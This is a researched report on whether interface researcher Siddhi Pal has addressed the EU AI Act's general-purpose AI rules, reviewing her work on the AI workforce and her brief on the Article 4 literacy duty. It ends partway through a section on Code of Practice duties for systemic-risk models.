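# Siddhi Pal and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

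## What Siddhi Pal has published, and what the general-purpose AI rules are

Siddhi Pal studies the AI workforce at interface, a European think tank on technology policy. As of 5 September 2026, no publication by her had turned up on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and general-purpose models are the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. Nothing by Pal turned up on the duties of these models' developers, the Act's stricter category for models "with systemic risk", or the computing threshold for that category. Nor did anything turn up on the AI Office, which supervises the developers, or on the drafting of the Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply.

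The main evidence is the catalogue of her think tank, interface. On 5 September 2026, *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications* listed ten titles under her name. Nine are about AI talent, and the tenth is about AI literacy, which the Act covers in a separate article. The catalogue would not show everything, though, because a comment at a workshop or a reply to a consultation may not lead to a publication. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in developing the Code, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

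Her job is in the same field as the work on the list. On her staff page, *Siddhi Pal*, the think tank interface describes her as leading its research on AI and labour markets, "with a focus on global talent flows, innovation and inclusion". Before that she was a policy adviser at the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where she worked on the shortage of advanced digital skills. She has also led programmes in India for Girl Up, the United Nations Foundation's gender justice campaign. She has degrees in public policy from Oxford and in organisational and social psychology from the London School of Economics.

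### The ten titles

In order of publication, they are:

- July 2024: *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?*, which Pal wrote alone, maps the migration of AI workers, their countries of origin and their degrees.
- Between July 2024 and April 2025: *AI's Missing Link*, with Ruggero Marino Lazzaroni and Paula Mendoza, is about the gender gap in the same workforce. The exact date is uncertain, but the next title on this list cites it as earlier work.
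- 29 April 2025: *Technical Tiers*, with Catherine Schneider and Lazzaroni, sorts AI workers into three classes by technical depth.
- 9 July 2025: *Solving Europe’s AI talent equation*, with Schneider and Laura Nurski, compares AI job vacancies with the available workers across European countries. The Brussels think tank CEPS carries it too.
- 11 September 2025: *La Dolce Vita Paradox*, with Schneider, is a case study of Italy, where 87.9% of AI workers took their first degree in the country.
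- 22 October 2025: *America's $100K H1B Visa Fee Just Created Europe's Biggest Tech Opportunity*, with Leonardo Quattrucci, is an op-ed on the new American charge for skilled-worker visas and Europe's chance to recruit the people it deters. It first appeared in German, in Tagesspiegel Background.
- 13 January 2026: *Decoupling Infrastructure and Talent*, with Schneider, uses Finland to argue that supercomputers do not by themselves bring AI workers to a country.
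- 29 April 2026: *Talent in, Talent out*, with Schneider and Lazzaroni, follows the movement of AI workers around the world between April 2024 and September 2025.
- 25 August 2026: *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, with Lucia Velasco and Schneider, proposes a way for employers to meet the Act's literacy duty.
- 2 September 2026: *Germany’s AI Divide*, with Schneider, describes the EU's largest AI workforce, about 117,000 people, by state and by industry.

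Most of the talent studies use data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that collects public professional profiles and job postings. Its 2024 dataset covered 659 million people, and Pal and her co-authors identified about 1.6 million of them as the world's technical AI workforce. For *Technical Tiers*, they drew 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries and used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, to generate written reasoning about each one and assign it a tier.

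Tier 0 is for people, such as business analysts, who know about AI or work near it but don't build it. Tier 1 is for software developers and data scientists who use no more than basic machine learning. Tier 2 is for people who develop, apply or research deep learning, the neural-network methods behind today's chatbots and image generators. To check the sorting, the team classified 100 profiles by hand, and the model got 80% of them right. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way. In its 2026 study, Interface acknowledges that individual classifications are noisy and puts more trust in the patterns for whole countries and tiers.

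The studies use the country of a person's first university degree as a proxy for where they come from. This is reasonable because only about 8% of bachelor's students in OECD countries study abroad, but it works less well for countries such as Australia that attract many foreign undergraduates.

Tier 2 is the part of this research closest to general-purpose AI models, because it includes some people who build them. Pal and her colleagues count these people and record where they trained and where they work now. The Act's duties attach to the model and to the company that puts it on the market, wherever its engineers come from, so the data could bear on the rules only indirectly, for instance on whether a regulator could hire enough specialists. As of 5 September 2026, no such argument by Pal had turned up, and no mention of general-purpose AI models had turned up in the Italian, Finnish and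 German studies, *Talent in, Talent out*, or the literacy brief.

In that last text, Velasco and colleagues mention voluntary "codes of conduct" as a possible place for literacy measures. These codes come under Article 95 of the Act and are unrelated to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but someone looking for Pal's views on the Code of Practice could confuse the two.

### Op-eds, interviews and events

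Pal's shorter pieces cover the same subject. Three that she wrote alone, all from the first half of 2025, appear in interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications*. An op-ed of 11 February is about how the EU might stop its technology workers from leaving. A position statement of 9 April, whose subtitle limits it to "workforce challenges", responds to the AI Continent Action Plan, the European Commission's programme for building up AI in Europe. *Advanced AI Expert Migration*, an op-ed of 29 May for the magazine Diplomatic Courier, advises governments to train specialists at home while also attracting them from abroad.

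Journalists and event organisers have gone to her for the same expertise. The newsletter Workcode interviewed her about skills, hiring, immigration and computing infrastructure. The interview is undated but must be later than October 2025, because she cites a Commission strategy from that month. The Parliament Magazine's *How Washington's visa overhaul could narrow Europe’s tech gap* cites her research for the estimate that the EU is short of roughly 1.2 million highly skilled technology workers.

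The most likely occasion for a discussion of advanced models was an evening on 2 April 2026 with the Brussels AGI Collective, a group interested in what advanced AI means for Europe. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as versatile as a person.) But its announcement, *Solving Europe's AI talent equation*, has the same title as Pal's 2025 study and describes the evening as being about talent. It mentions regulation only as one of the things Europe is spending money on. The announcement is weak evidence of what people said there.

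### Who at interface covers these rules

Other people at interface work on AI regulation. The programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists how "regulatory approaches affect both competitiveness and safety outcomes" among the programme's interests. It lists Nicole Lemke and James Besse under AI systems, markets and governance, and Schneider, Pal's most frequent co-author, under AI workforce and innovation.

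*From Code to Compliance*, by Lisa Soder and Ema Prović (2025), is the interface brief that deals directly with the general-purpose rules. It came out on 17 July 2025, a week after the Code of Practice, and explains the Code and assesses its prospects. Pal is not one of its authors. Soder is interface's acting head of technical AI governance, and Prović is an officer at the AI Office, whose work the brief discusses. A note at the end discloses Prović's role and says that the views are the authors' own and do not represent the Commission's position, though the Commission has the right to review what its staff publish. An opinion on the Code credited to "interface" may come from this brief.

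### The law in outline

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is a usable product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications, and may be built on somebody else's model. A model counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many different systems.

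The Act also distinguishes providers, which develop a model or system and place it on the market, from deployers, which use a system in their work. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds a recruitment tool on top of it, and a bank uses the tool to screen applicants. The first company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the second is the provider of an AI system, and the bank is a deployer. The general-purpose rules apply to the first company. The literacy duty that Pal has written about applies to the second company and the bank, and also to the first company if it sells its own chatbot.

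All providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, have further duties on safety and security. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, or by other means.

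The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Technology's Legal Edge notes that models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules, including by fines, started on 2 August 2026. When Soder and Prović wrote in July 2025 that the provisions would become "enforceable" that August, they were giving the date on which the duties began. The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025.

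## Pal's position on the AI literacy duty

Pal's only publication on the AI Act itself is the brief on the AI literacy duty, which she wrote with Catherine Schneider and Lucia Velasco, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin School. They argue that how much workers need to know about AI depends on what they do with it, so employers should sort them into three levels. They also want governments to hold off on certificates until there is a reliable way to measure whether training works. The brief is dated 25 August 2026, four weeks after the EU weakened the duty.

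### How Article 4 changed

The literacy duty is in Article 4 of the Act. Its original wording, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required providers and deployers to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems for them, though only "to their best extent". The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way, with an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. It has never defined what level is sufficient.

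The Commission's first proposal would have taken this general duty off employers altogether. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission explained that it and the member states would promote AI literacy "instead of enforcing unspecified obligations on operators". Only deployers of high-risk systems would have kept a duty to train. (A high-risk system is one in a use that the Act lists as consequential, such as recruitment or credit scoring.)

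Parliament and the member states' governments kept a weaker form of the general duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. They still have to consider what their people already know, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

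Pal told the news outlet EU Perspectives that this changes a duty to achieve a result into a duty to make an effort. She warned that a training log becomes full proof of compliance.

The first point slightly overstates what the old law required. The phrase "to their best extent" already made it a duty of effort, but that effort had a target. A regulator could have asked whether a company's training was enough to reach it, which is much harder to do now.

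Her warning about logs has some support from the German regulator. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* recommends good records so that an organisation can prove at any time that it complies. The agency expects more than an attendance list: the records should cover the content and length of the training, and the employer should regularly evaluate whether the training met its objectives. The agency adds that a lack of AI literacy can be a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. So a log of one generic video would be weak protection for a company whose recruiter had misused a screening tool. This is guidance, and a court might see it differently.

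### The three levels

The same duty covers an accountant who uses a chatbot and an operator who oversees a credit-scoring model. Velasco and colleagues therefore assign people to levels by how much they use AI and how serious the consequences could be, regardless of job title, seniority or technical background. A recruiter who has never written code can be at the top level. Pal's earlier Tiers 0 to 2 differ mainly in that they classify AI workers by technical depth.

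| Level | Who is in it | What they must understand | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, baseline | Everyone working for the organisation, including contractors and service providers | What AI is and is not; which systems the organisation uses; general risks such as invented output, bias and exposure of data | Awareness training or an equivalent measure |
| L1, operational | People who have to use an AI system in their role | The system's limits and typical failures; how to prompt it and check its output; disclosure and copyright duties; when to refer a problem upwards | Training on that system, with written reasons linking it to the role and the risks |
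| L2, oversight | People who operate or oversee a high-risk system | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunction and bias, and intervene or override it; which uses are high-risk and which the Act prohibits | An assessment of competence and the assignment of oversight, with a review at least once a year or when the system changes |

The levels are cumulative, so someone at L2 also needs everything in L0 and L1. Much of the content already exists. For L0, the authors point to DigComp 3.0, the EU's framework of digital skills, and to Elements of AI, a free Finnish course. For L1, they draw on a benchmark of workplace AI skills from Skills England, a British government body. L2 follows the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

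### The five steps in practice

The PDF of the brief gives employers five steps: listing the AI systems and the people who use them, assigning each person to a level, training them to that level, recording what was done and why, and reviewing the arrangement when systems or roles change.

For example, a publishing company with 40 employees might take an inventory and find a chatbot that everyone can use and a program that ranks job applications. Most staff ask the chatbot for an occasional summary, while one writer drafts with it every day and one recruiter works with the ranking program.

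All 40 people need L0, including those who never open the chatbot, and so do the company's freelancers. They learn that the chatbot can invent facts and that they shouldn't paste personal data into it. The company keeps a record of the session.

The writer also needs L1, which means learning how to check the chatbot's quotations and figures, when to disclose its use, and what copyright problems can arise. The company records this training and why the job calls for it.

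The recruiter needs all three levels. If the program starts to rank women lower than equally qualified men, the recruiter should be able to notice and know how to override the ranking. Besides keeping a training record, the company has to assess the recruiter's competence, document who is responsible for oversight, and review both at least once a year. The review also covers other staff, so an occasional user who comes to rely on the chatbot for drafting contracts would move up to L1.

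Some people are harder to place. The table in the brief reserves L1 for workers who are "required to use" AI, while the text below it applies L1 once a chatbot becomes "integral" to someone's job. A writer who chose to depend on the chatbot meets the second test but perhaps not the first. A recruiter who pastes applications into the ordinary chatbot presents a more serious problem, because the inventory would list the chatbot as an everyday tool even though this use is as consequential as the ranking program's. The Bundesnetzagentur handles this better by telling employers to ask what people use each system for.

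The agency's guidance also overlaps with much of the rest of the brief. It tells employers to identify needs, design measures, then record, evaluate and update them, and it suggests content in three stages, from basic understanding to role-specific training. The brief adds a rule for deciding who belongs at which level and what evidence the employer should keep for each.

### Why measurement should come before certificates

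Companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, but the law is about whether they understand how it fails and causes harm. Someone can be very good at prompting a chatbot and still not notice when it is wrong. The courses don't need accreditation, so a provider can sell one that looks compliant without testing whether anyone learned anything. Velasco and colleagues argue that introducing a certificate now would make such courses look rigorous.

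Their evidence on measurement is Lintner's (2024) *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, which covers questionnaires and tests that produce a score. Lintner screened 5,560 records and found 22 studies that validated 16 scales. Thirteen of the scales rely on self-ratings, and only three test performance. Most had good internal consistency, which means that answers to questions on the same theme fit together. Only a few had evidence of responsiveness, the ability to detect a change in someone's literacy, which an employer would need to find out whether a course had worked. Nobody had tested any of the 16 across cultures or for measurement error. The lack of cross-cultural testing matters for their proposal because they hope workers could take recognised skills from one country to another.

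Self-rating is a particular weakness. Lintner mentions research in which people were confident they could tell deepfakes from real footage but could not. Such people would score well on a questionnaire about their own abilities.

The brief overgeneralises slightly when it says the existing scales were made for students and general populations. One is for teachers using AI in their work, and Lintner thinks a knowledge test written for university students would arguably suit professionals too. In health care, *The Scale for AI Literacy in Health Care Workers* tested its instrument on 425 people at a large provider in Singapore, including administrative staff. But the review *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* found that most studies still relied on self-reports. None of these instruments would show a publishing company whether its recruiter can recognise a biased ranking, so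 the case for waiting is still fairly strong.

In the brief, the authors cite the Skills England benchmark as proof that a government benchmark can work. But people in Britain who complete courses assessed against it receive a government-backed digital badge, which is close to the kind of certificate the authors advise against. The authors give no results on what the badge holders learned.

The EU now plans to give AI literacy certificates to students, according to Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (November 2026). The objection is weaker for students, since several of the scales in Lintner's review are designed for them. One of these, a 20-question test for middle schools, has strong evidence of responsiveness.

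### Two texts with the same date

The brief exists as a PDF and a web page, both dated 25 August 2026, and their differences affect what one can attribute to Pal. In the PDF, Velasco and colleagues call the Omnibus a "provisional" agreement of May 2026 that "proposes to soften the duty", although it had been law for four weeks by then. Later in the PDF, they refer to "the amended law". On the web page, they treat the Omnibus as law throughout and give its number and the date it took effect.

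The web page is probably later than the PDF, because it cites the Commission's literacy guidance as updated on 27 July 2026, while the PDF cites the November 2025 version. As of 5 September 2026, neither text appeared to have a revision note.

The PDF is also more critical than the web page. It says twice that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. The web page contains neither statement, and it replaces the PDF's "No evidence yet shows that these trainings work" with a reference to three areas that need "particular attention". The PDF says the EU has produced no practical guidance for organisations, whereas the web page says the Commission supports them through its answers to questions and its collection of company practices. The table column headed "required understanding" in the PDF lists a "proportionate literacy objective" on the web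 page.

The change to Article 4 plausibly explains at least the missing sentences. Under the old article, one could ask whether a programme brought staff to a sufficient level, but an employer now complies by taking suitable measures. It therefore makes less sense to say that no programme has been shown to do what the article requires. Whether the training teaches staff anything is as uncertain as before, and both texts keep Lintner's findings and the advice to put measurement first.

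The web page is clearer about L2 but less useful on the five steps. The PDF's examples of L2 tools are biometric classification and predictive policing, some forms of which the Act bans. The web page replaces them with recruitment screening and credit checks. It also introduces a "five-step process", but the five points that follow are benefits and recommendations, and employers will need the PDF for the actual steps.

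### How well the proposal holds up

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council argue for a softer duty mainly for the sake of small companies. They say a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy would not suit every provider and deployer and adds to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. They refer to data on this burden without saying which data. They also call literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

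AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the result as a pragmatic adjustment that preserves the duty. AI Campus offers free online AI courses, so it has some interest in employers continuing to train staff. By contrast, the European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* argues that Brussels's drive to simplify its rules makes binding literacy mandates more necessary.

The three levels partly address the small-company objection. A business with a chatbot and no high-risk system would not have to deal with L2, and its L0 training could be a free course. It would still have to keep an inventory and write down its reasons for L1, which is a burden for a business with no compliance staff. However, employers may not make literacy a priority unprompted. A survey by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, found that about one in three European workers use AI tools at work, but only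 about 15% have had any AI-related training.

A harder problem is that the authors' scheme is untested. As of 5 September 2026, no trial of the three levels had been found in either text. The authors cite as a precedent Pal's classification of AI workers, which made national workforces easier to compare. That is some support for using levels, but it doesn't show whether a person trained to L1 makes fewer mistakes. The records at L0 and L1 are training logs, with written reasons added at L1. They don't measure learning, and Pal had warned about such logs. Only L2 calls for an assessment of competence, and the authors say that no validated way to measure understanding exists yet.

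The authors don't claim to have proved that the scheme works. They present the levels as a way to decide who needs which training, and they ask governments to commission the missing measurement with industry, training providers and researchers. This is fair as long as nobody treats the levels as a mark of quality. But they also suggest that employers use the levels as criteria when buying training. A vendor could then advertise an "L1 course" with no more evidence behind it than a certificate would have.

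The legal basis of L2 is weaker than the PDF suggests. Velasco and colleagues write there that L2, unlike the other levels, rests on binding law, and that the duties to train operators and arrange human oversight "remain in force". The Omnibus postponed the start of those duties, which are in Articles 14 and 26 of the Act, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms both new dates. The web page has the more careful wording "applicable requirements", but it doesn't mention the delay either.

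Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 applies to the publishing company's recruiter, but no stricter training rule in the Act does. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market at that date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private company that keeps using an unchanged screening program might therefore never come under the high-risk rules. For now L2 is mostly good practice, but it is still sensible preparation, because a biased ranking can hurt applicants and expose the employer to claims whatever the start date.

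### What the duty does not reach

Article 4 is about AI systems and the people who operate and use them. It affects a general-purpose model only through products built on it, such as a chatbot, and has no rules on how a developer trains the model or tests it for dangerous capabilities. Pal's position on literacy therefore doesn't show what she thinks of rules on training or testing.

Both sets of rules apply to a company that sells a chatbot built on its own model. National authorities generally enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, which predates the Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council have since given the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore check both the company's literacy measures and its compliance with the general-purpose rules,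 but good staff training would not make up for a failure to assess the model's risks.

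## Pal on regulation, talent and computing infrastructure

Pal has argued that Europe's approach to AI attracts skilled people and that supercomputers alone do not. These arguments are closer to the debate over general-purpose models than her work on literacy is, but they concern workers rather than the duties of model developers.

### The values argument

Pal (2025) published the op-ed *The EU's AI moment can stop tech talent brain drain* on 11 February, in the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris. She argues that the EU's path of innovation guided by democratic values is more attractive than Silicon Valley's focus on speed or China's focus on control. She expects it to attract people who would once have gone to the US, perhaps especially women.

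Pal's evidence is that tech hiring in Silicon Valley almost levelled off in 2024 while recruitment in the EU sped up. She adds that 37% of the EU's AI workforce comes from abroad, and that 28% of Ireland's comes from India.

The figures show that people come, but Pal cites no survey of why they do, and she gives no earlier figure to compare with the 37%. She also doesn't define "abroad". If it includes other member states, some of these people lived under the same EU law before and after they moved. The Irish number is also uncertain, because interface's 2026 talent report puts the Indian-trained share there at 21.9% in 2024 and 29.8% in 2025.

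Comparing countries is a better test. The AI Act is the same throughout the EU, so it can't explain why about half of Germany's AI workers took their degree abroad, compared with 12% of Italy's, although it could still raise the share in every member state. AI workers also move to countries outside the EU. Between 2024 and 2025, according to the same talent report, the Indian-trained share of the AI workforce rose from 28.2% to 33.4% in the United Arab Emirates and from 15.6% to 19.0% in the US.

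The op-ed's timing also makes it hard to read as a defence of the AI Act. The Act's first duties had applied for only nine days when it appeared, so the law would have had to attract engineers by its reputation. Pal never mentions the Act. She writes about inclusive workplaces and responsible development, and she also names simpler immigration procedures, €200 billion of announced investment, and President Trump's hostility to immigration in the United States, with which Europe is competing. An engineer could move for any of these reasons without having an opinion on the documentation duties of model developers.

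### What moves AI workers

Pal's later work gradually gives more weight to pay, visas and careers. In interface's *Technical Tiers*, published two months after the op-ed, she and her co-authors wrote that it was not enough to think about competitiveness only in terms of computing infrastructure or regulation. They still thought Europe's balance of innovation and social values put it in a unique position, but they also cited research finding that countries with points-based immigration systems attract about 1.5 times as many highly skilled migrants as countries that rely on employer demand.

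For interface's September 2025 case study of Italy, Pal and Schneider combined nearly 25,000 workforce profiles with seven interviews. They attribute the country's failure to attract foreigners to low salaries, the language barrier and poor career prospects for non-Italians. Tax breaks did bring Italians home. One scheme exempted 70–90% of a returning worker's income from tax, and people who qualified for such schemes were 27% more likely to return. About 75,000 Italians across all occupations came back in 2021. The government later narrowed the scheme, citing €1.3 billion in lost revenue.

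None of the interviewees quoted in the study gives Europe's approach to AI as a reason for moving. The closest reason is quality of life, which drew some of them to Milan. Pal told Science|Business, for *EU leaders hope the continent’s Dolce Vita will lure AI experts*, that these people were universally disappointed because the work culture is much the same in every AI hub. "Universally" is a strong word for so few interviews, but her account is hard to reconcile with the inclusive work cultures described in the op-ed.

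The emphasis had moved further by October 2025, when Pal and Quattrucci wrote in their op-ed on the American visa fee that Europe exports its talent because it doesn't offer competitive salaries or opportunities to scale. They proposed an "Innovation Visa" with a decision in 48 hours, valid for at least five years. The EU's existing Blue Card for skilled workers takes 90 days.

The 2026 talent report lists similar causes: visa costs, routes for students, tax breaks and finance. In France, its main cautionary case, visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9% in 2025, and the report cites the French government's own worry about financing. It also finds that, for the first time in its data, more AI workers were moving from the US to Europe than the other way.

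That reversal would support the op-ed's claim that the tide was turning, but the workforce data are from September 2025, the month in which Washington announced the $100,000 fee, so the fee can hardly have caused the shift. Other data point the other way. BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) reports that the US gained 2.4 percentage points of the market for mobile, highly skilled workers in the year to August 2025, while traditional European hubs lost share. In June 2026, BCG also reported that France was gaining in every category of talent. BCG tracks highly skilled workers of all kinds, with AI as one category, so the two sets of results needn't contradict each other, but they leave the trend too uncertain to credit to any one policy.

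There is also little evidence for the opposite claim, that European rules drive people away. The Parliament Magazine describes two German founders, Marvin von Hagen and Felix Schlegel, who took their AI start-up to the US because of Europe's bureaucracy and limited capital. Their complaint was about doing business in general, and the article doesn't connect it with the AI Act. The evidence on pay and research grants is firmer. According to Fortune (2025), associate professors in Europe earn half as much as those at top American institutions, even after adjustment for purchasing power, and public computer science grants at leading American institutions are twice as large as in Europe. Euronews (2026) reports that Europe has about 30% more AI talent per head than the US but a substantial net loss of senior people, which low pay and small grants could help explain.

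Pal's own work contains a fairly direct test of the values argument. Finland published one of Europe's first national AI strategies in 2017 and has a long record of ethical AI policy. In interface's Finland study, Pal and Schneider reason that if this attracted workers, experts should be clamouring to work there, and they aren't. They conclude that ethics and trust are "necessary but insufficient" for building a large AI workforce. Their evidence supports "insufficient" but not "necessary", since they examine no country without such policies. Even so, their conclusion differs sharply from the op-ed's claim that Europe was becoming "the obvious choice".

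### Finland and its supercomputer

The Finland study is mainly about computing. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission argued that powerful computers help attract academic, technical and industrial talent. Finland looked like a good place to test this claim because it has LUMI, one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. Pal and Schneider used workforce profiles from 2025 and six interviews, mostly with people in universities, government and industry. They coded the interviews by theme.

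LUMI is in Kajaani, in the northern region of Kainuu. It was Europe's fastest supercomputer from 2022 to 2024 and has since dropped to fourth. The paper finds very few AI workers in Kainuu but interprets this cautiously. The organisation that runs LUMI is based mainly in Espoo, next to Helsinki. Eleven countries share the machine, and researchers use it remotely. Much of the training is also remote or held at satellite hubs in the partner countries. Commercial data centres don't bring many jobs either. Google has invested more than €4.5 billion in Finnish infrastructure, and its campus in Hamina employs 400 people, including guards and electricians.

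A supercomputer can work without an AI workforce living nearby. It is harder to tell whether LUMI brought people to Finland as a whole, because the study has no figures from before LUMI opened and no comparison with a similar country that didn't build a supercomputer.

Finland's pool of about 25,000 AI professionals, which Pal and Schneider call "modest", amounts to about 4.5 per 1,000 people in a population of 5.6 million. That is more than the 4.19 in Ireland, the EU leader in the 2026 talent report. Their Italian study found nearly the same number of AI professionals in a country with ten times the population. Either Finland is unusually well supplied with AI workers or the count is too high. The Helsinki region's 9,000 are 36% of the Finnish total, not "almost half" as Pal and Schneider say. The region has about a third of the country's people and jobs, so AI workers are only slightly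 more concentrated there than the population and jobs overall.

The interviews are more persuasive on why foreigners stay away. Finland seems remote and its language difficult, and one interviewee said that most of the people they had managed to hire already had a spouse or another tie there. Kwak's OECD chapter, *Enriching human capital with more foreign talent*, also lists restrictive language requirements among the barriers. But these are Finnish problems, and a supercomputer in a country where foreigners find it easier to settle might attract more people.

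Pal and Schneider make five recommendations:

- Plan for workers separately from hardware, for example by putting training and research posts on site and requiring operators to hire locally. Governments should also consider who owns the infrastructure.
- Keep up gender equality policies for decades. Women are nearly 40% of Finland's AI workforce, which the authors link to parental leave and work-life balance.
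- Help foreign recruits to stay, with childcare, schools and health care in English and support for their partners.
- Develop several regional hubs, so that newcomers don't all settle around the capital.
- Create routes from introductory AI courses into technical training.

### The AI factories

Pal had already applied this reasoning to the EU's AI factories, centres built around public supercomputers where researchers and start-ups can develop AI models. In interface's *The Talent Domain*, her position statement of April 2025, she warned that 10 of the 13 planned factories were not close enough to existing pools of AI workers and could "stand partially empty". In a later interview she said that none of the 13 would be close to such a pool. She doesn't explain the change, and the statement doesn't define what counts as close enough. By April 2026 the network had grown to 19 factories and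 13 "antennas", which provide regional access, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

Her Finnish findings partly undercut the warning about empty factories. If scientists in other countries can use LUMI remotely, a factory far from any talent pool can be busy too. Distance matters more for a factory's own staff, and for a region that hopes to gain skilled jobs. One interviewee attributed LUMI's success with companies to free trials and quick help from named experts, and offering that help requires employing such experts.

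In the position statement, Pal calls investment in the factories a necessary prerequisite. She criticizes the Commission for expecting a workforce to follow once the hardware is in place.

This argument concerns where computers are located and who works with them, whereas the AI Act's training-compute threshold helps determine which models face stricter duties. A model trained in Kajaani that passed the threshold would face the same presumption of systemic risk even if all its engineers lived in Lisbon. Nothing in the Finland study is a reason to raise, lower or replace the threshold.

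### Shortages at both ends

Pal uses her three tiers of AI workers to identify which tiers Europe lacks. For the July 2025 brief, Pal and colleagues compared job advertisements from May 2023 to April 2024 with workers' online profiles from April 2024. The comparison covers 19 European countries.

| Tier | Average share of AI vacancies | Average share of AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI-literate | 29% | 22% |
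| 1: software and data | 47% | 63% |
| 2: researchers and engineers | 24% | 15% |

Tier 1 has more than its share of workers, and the other two tiers have less than theirs. In many countries there was roughly one worker for each vacancy in Tier 1, and roughly one for every two vacancies, or fewer, in the other tiers. The authors warn against reading this ratio as a measure of shortage, because most workers aren't looking for a job and not every vacancy stayed open all year. Because the percentages have to add up to 100, a large Tier 1 also makes the other two look small, whatever the actual numbers are.

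The Tier 0 gap is probably overstated. The profiles come from people the team had already identified as technical AI workers, whereas the advertisements include, for example, marketing jobs that ask for some familiarity with AI tools. A marketing manager who uses a chatbot every day but doesn't mention it online could be missing from the supply, even though a vacancy for the same job would count as demand. Deep learning specialists are more likely to mention their expertise on their profiles, which makes the Tier 2 gap more believable.

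Pal nevertheless thinks Tier 0 is the more pressing problem. In the interview, she cited a Commission figure that only 13.5% of EU companies use AI. She said that a lot of money goes into top-end infrastructure, while the people who make AI work inside ordinary companies get too little attention. Low adoption doesn't prove that companies lack capable users, since they may also hold back because of cost or because they see no use for the technology. Still, the priority she gives Tier 0 fits her later work on literacy.

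She also described the tiers as stackable, so that a company short of Tier 2 people could train its Tier 1 staff. In the July brief, she and her co-authors are more cautious about moving people from Tier 0 to Tier 2. They write that this may take several years of education, and that it would be more realistic to teach most people AI skills useful in their current jobs. That would help a company that wants its analysts to use AI well, but would do little for one that needs people to build a general-purpose model.

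## How interface's Lisa Soder and Ema Prović assess the general-purpose AI rules

Lisa Soder, Pal's colleague, and Ema Prović of the AI Office wrote the think tank's assessment of the general-purpose rules, *From Code to Compliance* (July 2025). Pal was not an author. They describe the Code of Practice as the first major attempt to turn general safety principles into rules that a regulator can enforce. They think its success depends on whether the EU has the political will and expertise to enforce it.

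### Why the EU wanted a code

The AI Act's drafters chose general rules over detailed ones. Detailed rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date, but general ones leave companies unsure what to do. The drafters required "state-of-the-art" measures and an assessment of systemic risks, and left the details for later. European standards bodies would normally supply them, but that can take years, and the duties were due to apply in August 2025.

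The Code filled the gap. The AI Office organised its drafting, which 13 scientists led over eleven months and four rounds. Companies, universities, civil society groups and governments contributed in workshops or in writing.

Soder and Prović expect providers that don't sign to face closer scrutiny, and they read the Code as a guide to how the Commission will interpret the Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta signed nothing, but the Act binds providers whether or not they sign the Code.

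### What every provider must do

Under the Code's first chapter, on transparency, providers must document their models, keep the documentation up to date, and share it with authorities and with companies that build on the model. A firm making a recruitment tool, for example, needs to know the limits of the language model underneath it. The Code includes a standard form for the documentation. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

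The copyright chapter has no such exemption. Its five measures cover a provider's copyright policy, the behaviour of its web crawlers (the programs that collect pages for training), and the risk of infringement. A provider that follows them can show that it meets the AI Act's copyright provisions, but a court could still find that it broke copyright law.

### What the most capable models add

For models with systemic risk, the third chapter starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a document in which the company sets out how it will identify, assess and reduce serious risks, including the level of risk at which it will act. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar policies, but the Code is more specific about what they must contain.

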